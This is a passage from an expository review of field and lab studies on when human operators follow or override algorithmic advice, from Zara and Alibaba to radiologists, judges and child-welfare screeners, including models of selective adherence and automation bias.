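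#### Two changes to the screen

Zara tried to shift managers' attention from stock to revenue. In the summer sale of 2011, it began showing them an on-screen score, calculated as revenue from the sale divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. Adherence did not change significantly. A year later, Zara added the manager's own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores.

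The comparison probably made the score easier to interpret. A manager may not know whether 43 out of 100 is good, but will understand that it is worse than last year's 47.

This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. Zara changed the screens in all countries at once, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the own-store countries as a comparison group. Managers in those countries also saw the new figures and had helped to shape the changes. If the figures increased their adherence too, the comparison understates the benefit.

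Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had previously adhered least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had adhered most. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, since unusually low or high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that doesn't explain the average rise across the franchises.

Zara's revenue score also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the company did not randomly vary who could override the system, so other factors could have contributed. The main evidence that overrides cost Zara money is therefore the pilot, which tested the whole system rather than individual overrides. Even after both changes, average adherence remained below 70%.

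### Predicting which boxes workers will refuse

Zara tried to change how managers responded to its advice, but a company can also change the advice itself. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this in warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm there prescribes which items packers should put in which box and in what order. It is designed to fill boxes efficiently, but tight arrangements can be awkward to pack by hand.

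Packers departed from the instructions for only 5.8% of packages. According to a summary by Imdahl, packers chose a larger box in roughly three quarters of the switches, and switching increased packing time by about 50%.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for departing from the instructions. In an *information deviation*, the packer has found a better solution, for example because a coat folds up smaller than the algorithm expected. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer cannot or does not want to carry out the instructions exactly. Switching to a smaller box usually suggests that the packer had better information, while switching to a larger one suggests that the packing plan was too difficult.

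The researchers trained a program to predict when packers would switch to a larger box. A new packing algorithm then adjusted its instructions in advance for the packages where a switch was predicted. A large field experiment randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, a relative fall of 19.3%. It also reduced their average packing time by 4.5%.

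The new instructions were closer to what packers would have done anyway, so agreement would probably have risen even if the change had been useless. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that packers had come to trust the algorithm. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the new advice helped. The time saved across the whole warehouse must have been smaller, because the algorithm adjusted only some of the packages.

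The experiment also shows why prediction matters. Suppose that the algorithm recommends a larger box from the start, which saves an amount *g* when the packer would have switched and wastes an amount *c* when the smaller box would have been fine. If *p* is the probability of a switch, the larger box is worth recommending when

p × g > (1 − p) × c.

For a targeted package, the probability p of a switch is 0.295, so recommending a larger box is worthwhile only if avoiding a switch saves at least about 2.4 times the cost of an unnecessarily large box. Across all packages, only about 4.4% are packed in a larger box than instructed, so the saving would have to be about 22 times the cost. Recommending larger boxes for every package would therefore waste a lot of cardboard to prevent a few switches.

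Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend planning for refusals, and Sun and colleagues provide a rare field test of that approach. Choosing boxes is a much simpler problem than the one Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study, since the choice of one customer's box has little effect on the next. Most of the refusals continued during the test, with packers still switching to a larger box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages.

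### Allowing two overrides

A company can also keep its advice unchanged and limit how often workers may refuse it. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company. The company has more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products, and an AI system decides how many units of each product to put in each machine.

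The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three groups. One group could not override the system, and another could override it freely. Workers in the third could make at most two downward overrides per machine, meaning that they could reduce the planned stock of no more than two products. Compared with no overrides, the results were:

| Workers' right to override | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
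| Unlimited | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | no loss |

Lower inventory ties up less money and leaves fewer drinks and snacks to expire. But workers with unlimited overrides removed some products that customers would have bought. Those with only two overrides achieved about two thirds of the reduction in inventory without losing sales.

#### Why workers chose better

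Zhao and colleagues call the mechanism *selective filtering*: workers who have few overrides keep them for the cases where they matter most. Suppose a worker would like to reduce five products in one machine. The worker knows that the office next to the machine will be closed next week, so two kinds of hot drink will hardly sell. Reducing each of these is worth 5. The other three reductions come from a vague feeling that the machine is too full, and each of them loses 4 in sales. With free overrides, the worker makes all five changes for a total of

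2 × 5 − 3 × 4 = −2.

With a limit of two overrides, the worker keeps the two good changes and gains 10. Under the limit, using an override on a doubtful product means giving up a better use elsewhere.

The capped workers seem to have chosen better products to reduce. If they had only made fewer overrides of the same quality, two thirds of the reduction in inventory should have come with about two thirds of the loss in sales, or roughly 0.8%, but they avoided this loss.

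Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by estimating *local average treatment effects*, which here are the average effects of an override on products for which the worker's right to override changed the decision. For example, if that right changes one decision in ten and lowers sales by 1% overall, the changed decisions lower sales by about 10% on average, provided that the right does not affect sales of the other products. Random assignment makes this calculation possible because the groups would otherwise have had similar sales.

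The cap worked best with experienced workers, growing products and products with high incentives for the worker. The result for growing products agrees with Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment. Experienced workers probably have more private information, and higher incentives give workers more reason to use it for the company's benefit. In a simulation, adapting the policy to each case increased the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this version on workers.

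#### Where a cap could fail

A cap helps only if workers can recognise their best overrides. In the example, a worker who picked two of the five changes at random would lose 0.8 on average, which is better than losing 2 with free overrides but worse than making no changes. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, an operator can change only a few habits and chooses the worst ones to change. The vending-machine workers evidently chose much better.

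The right limit also depends on how much information arrives at once. If a school closes for the summer, a worker may have good reason to stock less of every product in its machine, and a limit of two overrides would prevent most of the necessary changes. Zhao and colleagues tested only one limit, in a business where a wrong decision loses a few sales. The same limit would be unreasonable in medicine, where it could require a doctor who had already used two overrides to give a third patient the wrong dose.

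### Blocking overrides after a stockout

A limit on the number of overrides applies to all overrides alike. If a company can identify the situations in which people tend to make mistakes, it can restrict overrides only in those situations. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* studied one such situation at an upmarket European supermarket chain, where a system proposes orders for packaged meat and ready-made meals.

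After a product sells out, the person ordering it often reduces the next order the system proposes, even though running out would seem a reason to order more. The researchers attribute this to *censorship bias*, the mistake of treating recorded sales as the whole demand. If customers want ten lasagnes but the shop has only six, the records show six sales. A system that allows for lost sales may propose ten for the next day, which looks excessive to someone who remembers selling six.

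In three stores, staff accepted 79% of 11,343 proposals unchanged. They reduced 14.6% of proposals when the product had not recently sold out and 20.7% when it had. After the researchers allowed for other influences, such as the size of the proposed order, a recent stockout still made a reduction about 22% more likely.

When staff reduced an order after a recent stockout, the estimated probability that the product would sell out again was 37%, compared with 15% when they reduced an order at another time. In the fitted model, most of this gap arises because products that have just sold out are more likely to do so again whatever staff order, not because of bias.

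The researchers then collected records from two other stores and calculated what would have happened if the system had blocked certain reductions. Staff had made 842 reductions, and 154 of them led to a stockout. The other 82% reduced stock without emptying the shelf. The results for three ways of blocking were:

| Reductions blocked | Number | Share that had led to a stockout | Extra profit for each €1 of extra holding costs |
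|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 20% | €0.61 |
| Larger than average | 293 | 15% | €1.55 |
| Made after a recent stockout | 128 | 40% | €4.26 |

The last column combines the researchers' estimates of changes in profits and holding costs with their finding that a typical product's profit margin was 4.14 times its holding cost. Blocking small reductions would prevent the most stockouts but would cost more than it earned. Blocking reductions after a stockout would affect far fewer decisions and give the best return, even though 60% of the reductions it would block had done no harm.

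A block might work less well in practice than calculated here. Staff could respond by reducing other orders, and some customers who find no lasagne buy a different meal, so the shop loses less from an empty shelf than the calculation allows for. A warning might be a useful compromise. It could remind staff that yesterday's sales stopped when the shelf was empty, but still let them reduce the order if they know demand is about to fall.

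### Low adherence as a warning sign

Overrides can be a problem even when employees follow most recommendations. At the first car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode most recommendations, the overrides were harmful on average, though not for growing products. Alibaba's packers refused instructions about one twelfth as often as those merchants, but their refusals still slowed the work enough to justify a new algorithm.

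The total effect of overrides is

number of overrides × average effect of an override.

Even a perfectly measured adherence rate reflects only the number of overrides, not their average effect. That effect can be positive or negative, and it can change with the number of overrides, as it did when Zhao and colleagues limited workers to two.

Their experiment is also the clearest evidence against treating full adherence as the goal. Workers without override rights carried out every one of the system's stocking decisions. Workers allowed two overrides adhered less but kept less stock and sold just as much. Unlimited overrides lowered sales, so the best adherence rate in this business was between full adherence and the rate workers chose when they could override freely.

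Low adherence can also reveal a fault in the advisor, as it did with the supermarket system that did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries. To find such faults, a company has to check which recommendations employees reject and in which direction they change them. Asking employees for their reasons helps, but they may not admit that they wanted less work, and people with censorship bias are unaware of it.

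A more reliable method is to block a random share of employees' overrides, follow the recommendations instead, and compare the results with those of the overrides that went ahead. If the blocked overrides would mostly have helped, the company should improve the advice or allow more discretion. This risks little when the decision concerns a few cans of coffee, but it would be unacceptable for insulin doses, because overriding the doctor at random could injure a patient.

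## Whether people follow good advice and refuse bad advice

An override can correct a mistake or introduce one, so its value depends on which recommendations the operator refuses. The car-parts managers refused good and bad recommendations about equally often, while the vending-machine workers with only two overrides seem to have chosen them well. Researchers have also studied whether doctors, judges, child-welfare workers and participants in laboratory tasks with AI systems can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

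### Two rates instead of one

A designer needs two rates to describe how well an operator follows good advice and refuses bad advice: the probability c that the operator follows a correct recommendation and the probability w that they follow a wrong one. *Selective adherence* means that c is higher than w. "Following" means choosing the recommended option for any reason, so both are agreement rates.

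Suppose that there are two options and the advisor is right 80% of the time. The operator makes the right decision by following correct advice or refusing wrong advice:

accuracy = 0.8c + 0.2(1 − w).

The four operators below all choose the recommended option 70% of the time.

| Operator | Correct advice followed (c) | Wrong advice followed (w) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every wrong recommendation | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |
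| Refuses at random | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Usually relies on their own judgement | 79% | 36% | 76% |
| Refuses every wrong recommendation | 87.5% | 0% | 90% |

The third operator follows the advisor blindly in one case out of seven, chosen at random. In the other six, they decide for themselves and are right 75% of the time, whether or not the advisor is right. This is the mixture model with a competent baseline. The operator can't tell when the advisor is wrong, but still agrees with correct advice more than twice as often as with wrong advice because their own judgement is usually right. A gap between c and w is therefore weak evidence that people know when to follow advice.

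An operator who always followed this advisor would be right 80% of the time, and only the last operator does better. With two options, overriding the advisor raises accuracy above 80% only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. Correct recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so the operator has to refuse wrong ones at more than four times the rate of correct ones. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, that rate has to be more than 19 times as high.

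People often do worse by choosing which advice to follow than they would by following all of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 adverts with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. To do better than always following the advice, participants had to refuse wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they refused correct advice. Averaged over the four versions of the display, they followed about 72% of the correct recommendations and 61% of the wrong ones, so their refusal rate was only 1.4 times as high for wrong advice as for correct advice. Their decisions were right 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had always followed the advice.

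Even the small gap between 72% and 61% may not mean that participants had any sense of when the AI system was wrong. Someone who followed it at random a third of the time, and otherwise relied on their own judgement, which was right 58% of the time, would produce the same two figures. The experiment had no group without advice, so there is no measure of how good participants' own judgement was.

Recording a first answer before showing the advice allows a better test. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a measure that compares how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer with how often they switch to wrong advice after a correct first answer. The two rates should be equal if people follow advice at random, and the first should be higher if they can tell good advice from bad.

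### How often people rely and how well they choose

The 62% accuracy in the example is 38 points below 100%. An operator who follows 70% of the advice can reach at most 90%, so 10 of those points come from refusing too often. The other 28 come from choosing the wrong recommendations to refuse.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, defines the *reliance level* as the probability that a person follows the AI system's recommendation when the two disagree. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI system each are to be right.

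For example, an operator and an advisor might disagree on 100 decisions with two options each, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty cases are routine, and the advisor is right in 45 of them. The other 50 are unusual, and the operator is right in 35. Always following the advisor gives 60 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker follows the advisor in routine cases and the operator in unusual ones, which gives 80. Working together can therefore add at most 20 correct decisions, and the framework measures losses as shares of this gain.

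| How the operator decides | Reliance level | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows in all routine cases and no others | 50% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows in all routine cases and 20 unusual ones | 70% | 72 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Follows in 70 cases chosen at random | 70% | 54 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Follows in 50 cases chosen at random | 50% | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |

*Reliance loss* is what a person loses by relying too often or too seldom, even if they choose the cases perfectly. *Discrimination loss* is what they lose by choosing the wrong cases. The last operator has the ideal reliance level but the worst result. If a training course lowered the third operator's reliance from 70% to the ideal 50% without teaching them to recognise unusual cases, they would make four fewer correct decisions.

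Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

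In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw the AI system's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap highlighting parts of the review, although the two groups had similar reliance losses.

The ideal decision-maker in these comparisons is hard to match because the main analysis calculates its choices from the experiment's own results, which exaggerates what anyone could have known in advance. A more cautious version of the analysis supported the same conclusions.

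*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates people's ability to tell correct from incorrect advice from their general reluctance to take advice. In its model, improving that ability always improves accuracy, while reducing reluctance helps when the AI system is much better than the person. For example, under the two-option formula, if an operator becomes 10 points more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice from an advisor that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, even though the operator is no better at telling when the advisor is wrong.

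### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Much of the psychological research concerns people's general willingness to take advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants see how well a statistical model forecast outcomes before they chose between its forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

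A person who stops using an algorithm after one bad forecast refuses its correct forecasts along with its wrong ones. This is a poor way to learn whether to trust an algorithm, because even one that is right 80% of the time will soon make a visible mistake.

People are less averse to using an algorithm when they have some control over the result. In the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between using their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to have wanted some say in the forecast more than the freedom to correct large errors.

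Control over when advice appears may also affect whether people follow it. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) compared a system that decides when to show a prediction with one that lets people request it. Their results suggest that people may adhere less to a prediction that appears automatically. This could be because people probably ask for advice when they are unsure, and would then be readier to accept it however it appeared.

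Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

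The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are more compatible than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes and then made one choice between forecasters. Logg and colleagues compared how much weight people gave to advice from algorithms and from other people, and found that participants gave too little weight to advice overall. They also tested national security professionals, who discounted advice from both sources and forecast less accurately as a result.

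Later reviews also find that whether people prefer AI to humans depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need a personal approach, as in forecasting a product's sales. They preferred humans if either condition was not met. For example, they were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer, even though it does so at least as well as people.

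Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging AI would be more favourable than one judging the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They attribute part of the aversion to how researchers study it, and say consumers' attitudes are changing rapidly.

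A designer needs to know whether people follow recommendations too rarely or too often, which is the source of reliance loss, and whether the recommendations they refuse are the bad ones. Even a settled answer about aversion would cover only the first.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of checking. It makes operators more likely to follow wrong advice, as in the soldier-spotting experiment.

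Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better advisor can make people more likely to follow bad advice. In a simple version of the argument, a correct decision is worth 1, and a thorough check always reveals the right answer but subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If the advisor is right 75% of the time, the operator does better by checking, because 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 is more than 0.75. If the advisor is right 85% of the time, the operator does better by following without checking. Improving the advisor therefore lowers the accuracy of the final decisions from 100% to 85%.

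To test this, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select candidates with strong mathematical ability. Test scores of real people provided the correct answers. The recruiters randomly received no algorithm, one of two imperfect algorithms or one that was always right, and they knew how accurate their algorithm was. They practised on the first 12 applications. On the other 32, the estimates were:

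| Algorithm's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. It is much less certain that they also made better decisions. Their accuracy was one percentage point higher, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined accuracy with the recruiters' stated confidence, and that difference was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

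By a rough estimate from the averages, recruiters seem to have followed about 69% of the weaker algorithm's correct recommendations and only 5% of its wrong ones. With the better algorithm, they seem to have followed about 78% of the correct ones and nearly half of the wrong ones. This would be expected if they had stopped checking, but the better algorithm's mistakes were probably also harder to spot, since it made fewer of the easier ones.

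In the experiment, recruiters who had always followed the better algorithm would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points more than either group with an imperfect algorithm achieved. The recruiters fell short because of their overrides, even though they also missed many of the algorithm's errors. A weaker algorithm therefore makes sense only if the company needs the recruiters' attention for something the algorithm cannot do, although some people cite the experiment as an argument for giving people a worse advisor.

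This result is not unusual. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

### Advisors that disclose their weaknesses

If people cannot tell when an advisor is wrong, the advisor could warn them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people who judged whether someone's income was above $80,000. The AI system was right in 32 of the 40 scored cases. It seemed appropriately unsure in four of its eight mistakes and overconfident in the other four.

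The researchers randomly assigned participants who had an AI system to one of four displays. One gave only the recommendation, and another added that the system was right 80% of the time. A third showed the system's confidence in each case. The fourth showed how often the system had been right for similar people. This figure came from a second model, a decision tree trained to find the kinds of people for whom the first model made mistakes.

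In the table, the odds of following advice are relative to the group that saw only the recommendation.

| Display | Correct decisions | Odds: correct advice | Odds: wrong and unsure | Odds: wrong and overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in each case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

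Participants without any AI system were right 78.0% of the time. Only the groups that saw information about each case did significantly better, and only they exceeded the AI system's accuracy of 80%.

These participants refused more of the mistaken advice that came with a warning but accepted more of the mistaken advice that came without one. For someone who would otherwise follow 80% of the advice, multiplying the odds by 0.6 lowers this to about 71%, and multiplying them by 2.8 raises it to about 92%. People had learned to follow the display, so it helped them only when it was right. Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which half of the mistakes carried a warning. The same display could do harm if the advisor were overconfident about most of its mistakes.

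Behzad and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that information about similar people calibrates trust slightly better than confidence scores. Participants given one or the other did not differ significantly in how they responded to wrong advice, and those given confidence scores made slightly more correct decisions.

More detail can also lead people to follow more advice without becoming more selective. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two further verdicts, one based only on the car's photographs and one based only on its technical details. The extra verdicts raised the share of correct advice followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice refused from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations also led people to follow more correct advice, but had no clear effect on how often they refused wrong advice.

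The extra verdicts affected decisions only when they agreed with each other. Participants apparently took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. The same inference might help people with an advisor whose verdicts do agree more often when they are correct.

### Following halfway

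In the two-rate model, people either follow a recommendation or refuse it, but when the decision is an amount, many follow it partly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice.

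About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Some 81% of participants revised their portfolio, 95% of those moved towards the advice, and they made about half of the suggested change. Multiplying these three figures gives 38%, close to the measured total, so the 37% reflects partial changes by most participants rather than 37% of them copying the advice and the rest ignoring it.

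A single θ of 0.37 would predict the average portfolio well, but not the results for individuals. The same problem could arise with insulin. Suppose the right dose is 20 units, the advisor recommends it, and doctors would usually give 10. If half the doctors follow the advice and half refuse it, half the patients receive 10 units too little. If every doctor moves halfway to the recommended dose, every patient receives 5 units too little. The average dose is 15 in both cases, but if harm equals the square of the error, the average harm is 50 in the first case and 25 in the second.

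People in the pension experiment showed little sign of taking advice when they needed it most. Participants whose first portfolio was less efficient than the recommended one revised it more, but did not end up significantly closer to the recommendation. Those who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better in every respect revised it as much as others did, but less of the change was toward the recommendation. A short rationale made no detectable difference. Pension choices also have no single correct answer, since a cautious person may reasonably reject an aggressive portfolio.

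### Experience

Experts should be better at spotting an advisor's mistakes but may be less willing to accept its advice. Allen and Choudhury studied both effects in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, using 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. Each worker received four help requests to resolve by hand and, in most cases, the same four to resolve with a new tool. The tool listed likely solutions from a library of about 7,000 and could carry out the one the worker chose. Its top suggestion was correct about 90% of the time.

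Only workers with moderate experience resolved significantly more requests with the tool than without it. The least experienced did worse with it, and the most experienced did about equally well either way. These two groups often gave up on a request in the tool even though its suggestion was correct.

Beginners and the most experienced workers seem to have given up on requests for different reasons. Beginners gave up on harder requests, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer on average than the requests the beginners attempted. The most experienced workers gave up on requests that were no harder than the others. In interviews, beginners said they could not judge whether a suggestion was right. Senior staff worried about side effects on connected systems, for which they would be responsible, and did not want to run a solution "blindly".

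Two groups with similar refusal rates may therefore need different help. Beginners might benefit from a clearer description of the problem, while senior staff would probably want to see what the tool was about to do. Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and workers of different seniority received different requests. But the pattern also appeared among workers at a single level, so the difference in requests is a less likely explanation.

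### Drug alerts and X-rays

For decades, hospitals have used a simple kind of automated advisor, an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, analysed 157,483 alerts and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate.

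These averages conceal very different kinds of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function calls for a different drug or dose | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. Roughly 71% of all allergy alerts led to an appropriate override, compared with 9% of kidney alerts. Allergy records often include old or mild reactions that doctors can safely disregard, which might explain much of the difference. Trying to reduce all overrides would discourage appropriate and inappropriate ones alike, so a hospital would do better to remove unnecessary allergy alerts and find out why doctors dismiss kidney alerts.

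The study assessed only overrides, so it does not show how many of the alerts that doctors obeyed were wrong. An experiment in which the correct answers are known can measure this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The system's suggestions were correct in all ten practice cases, but the researchers had made them wrong in 12 of the 40 cases that followed.

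| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was correct | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice without making them less accurate when the advice was correct. The most experienced IT workers, by contrast, rejected good suggestions too. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases with misleading advice. The advice was always correct in the practice round, which may have made all the radiologists more trusting than they would be with a system whose mistakes they had seen.

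Radiologists can also give advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight compared with their own and treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI system than to both.

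### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Judges in many US courts see an algorithm's risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Their overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods to deal with this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

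The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to react less strongly to striking events. Taking away every judge's discretion would improve the average result but also prevent these judges from making their better decisions. A court could try to identify them and learn what information they use, though it would need many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck.

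Experiments with members of the public are a poor substitute for such data. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. With the AI system's help, participants did better than people working alone when they gave a probability, but only about as well when they had to answer yes or no. The same advice can improve people's estimates without improving their decisions. Judges, unlike these participants, also face the defendant in person and have to answer for the outcome.

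Child-welfare workers provide the clearest evidence of selective adherence in the field. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some calls, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores workers saw with those they should have seen.

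Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. This shows that they caught some calculation errors. It is weaker evidence that they could spot a correctly calculated score that was misleading about a particular child, because the researchers judged whether a score was wrong by comparing it with the recalculated score.

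### When refusals are close to random

The assumption that refusals are unrelated to the quality of the advice is a reasonable approximation for most of the judges, and for the car-parts managers in the product category described earlier. The used-car experiment is also consistent with this assumption. Its participants had the same photographs and technical details as the AI system, and no obvious source of further information.

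The assumption fails in two ways that require different remedies. In the income experiment, participants refused more often when the display indicated low confidence. Because the displayed confidence is known, a designer can include it in the state and estimate a separate adherence rate for each level. Refusals within each level might then be close to random, in which case the usual methods for finding the best advice would still work. The same applies to drug alerts, where the hospital knows which alerts concern allergies and which concern kidneys.

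The child-welfare workers and the best judges, like the doctor who asks about lunch, relied on information that the advisor did not have, so estimating a separate adherence rate for each recorded state would not help. A designer who assumes that refusals are random will undervalue the operator's overrides and may restrict them too much. In the example with two options, the advice is right 80% of the time and the operator follows 70% of it. A designer who knew only these rates and assumed random refusals would predict an accuracy of 62% and consider full automation a clear improvement. But if the operator refuses every wrong recommendation, accuracy is already 90%, and automation would lower it to 80%.

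Operators with private information improve on an advisor's accuracy only if they override it selectively, and the selectivity required rises quickly as the advisor improves. Suppose an operator refuses 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, a ratio of 6. These refusal rates raise accuracy from 80% to 84% when the advisor is right 80% of the time, but lower it from 95% to 88.5% when the advisor is right 95% of the time.

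## Adherence that changes with experience

Operators learn from what happens when they follow or refuse advice. A doctor who accepts a recommended dose and sees the patient recover may accept the next one more readily, while a driver who ignores a detour and still gets home on time may ignore more of them. A fixed θ leaves out this learning, and so does a separate θ for every state, because both imply that the operator will respond to the hundredth recommendation as they did to the first.

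### Trust, self-confidence and false alarms

In the early 1990s, the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. Faults in the plant lowered people's trust, which recovered only gradually. In a 1994 paper, they reported that people tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it was greater than their confidence in themselves, and to take over otherwise.

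The adherence rate can change even if the automation does not. An operator who makes several mistakes under manual control may hand more of the work to the automation. People also learn mostly about the option they are using, so someone who switches to manual control after a fault may not find out that the automation is working again.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how people respond to alarms that are often false. About 90% of their participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a habit called *probability matching*. The others tended to respond to all alarms or to none.

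Matching one's response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and responding to a true alarm is worth as much as ignoring a false one. Someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms makes the right choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, but someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time.

Matching also means that a designer can't change the alarm and expect θ to stay the same. Take a system that faces 100 faults and compare two settings:

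| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Faults acted on by people who match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 90 | 60 | 60% | 54 |
| More sensitive | 99 | 231 | 30% | 30 |

A designer who measured θ = 0.6 with the less sensitive alarm and assumed θ was fixed would expect operators to act on 59 faults with the more sensitive alarm, but they would act on about half that many.

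### An operator who never finds out

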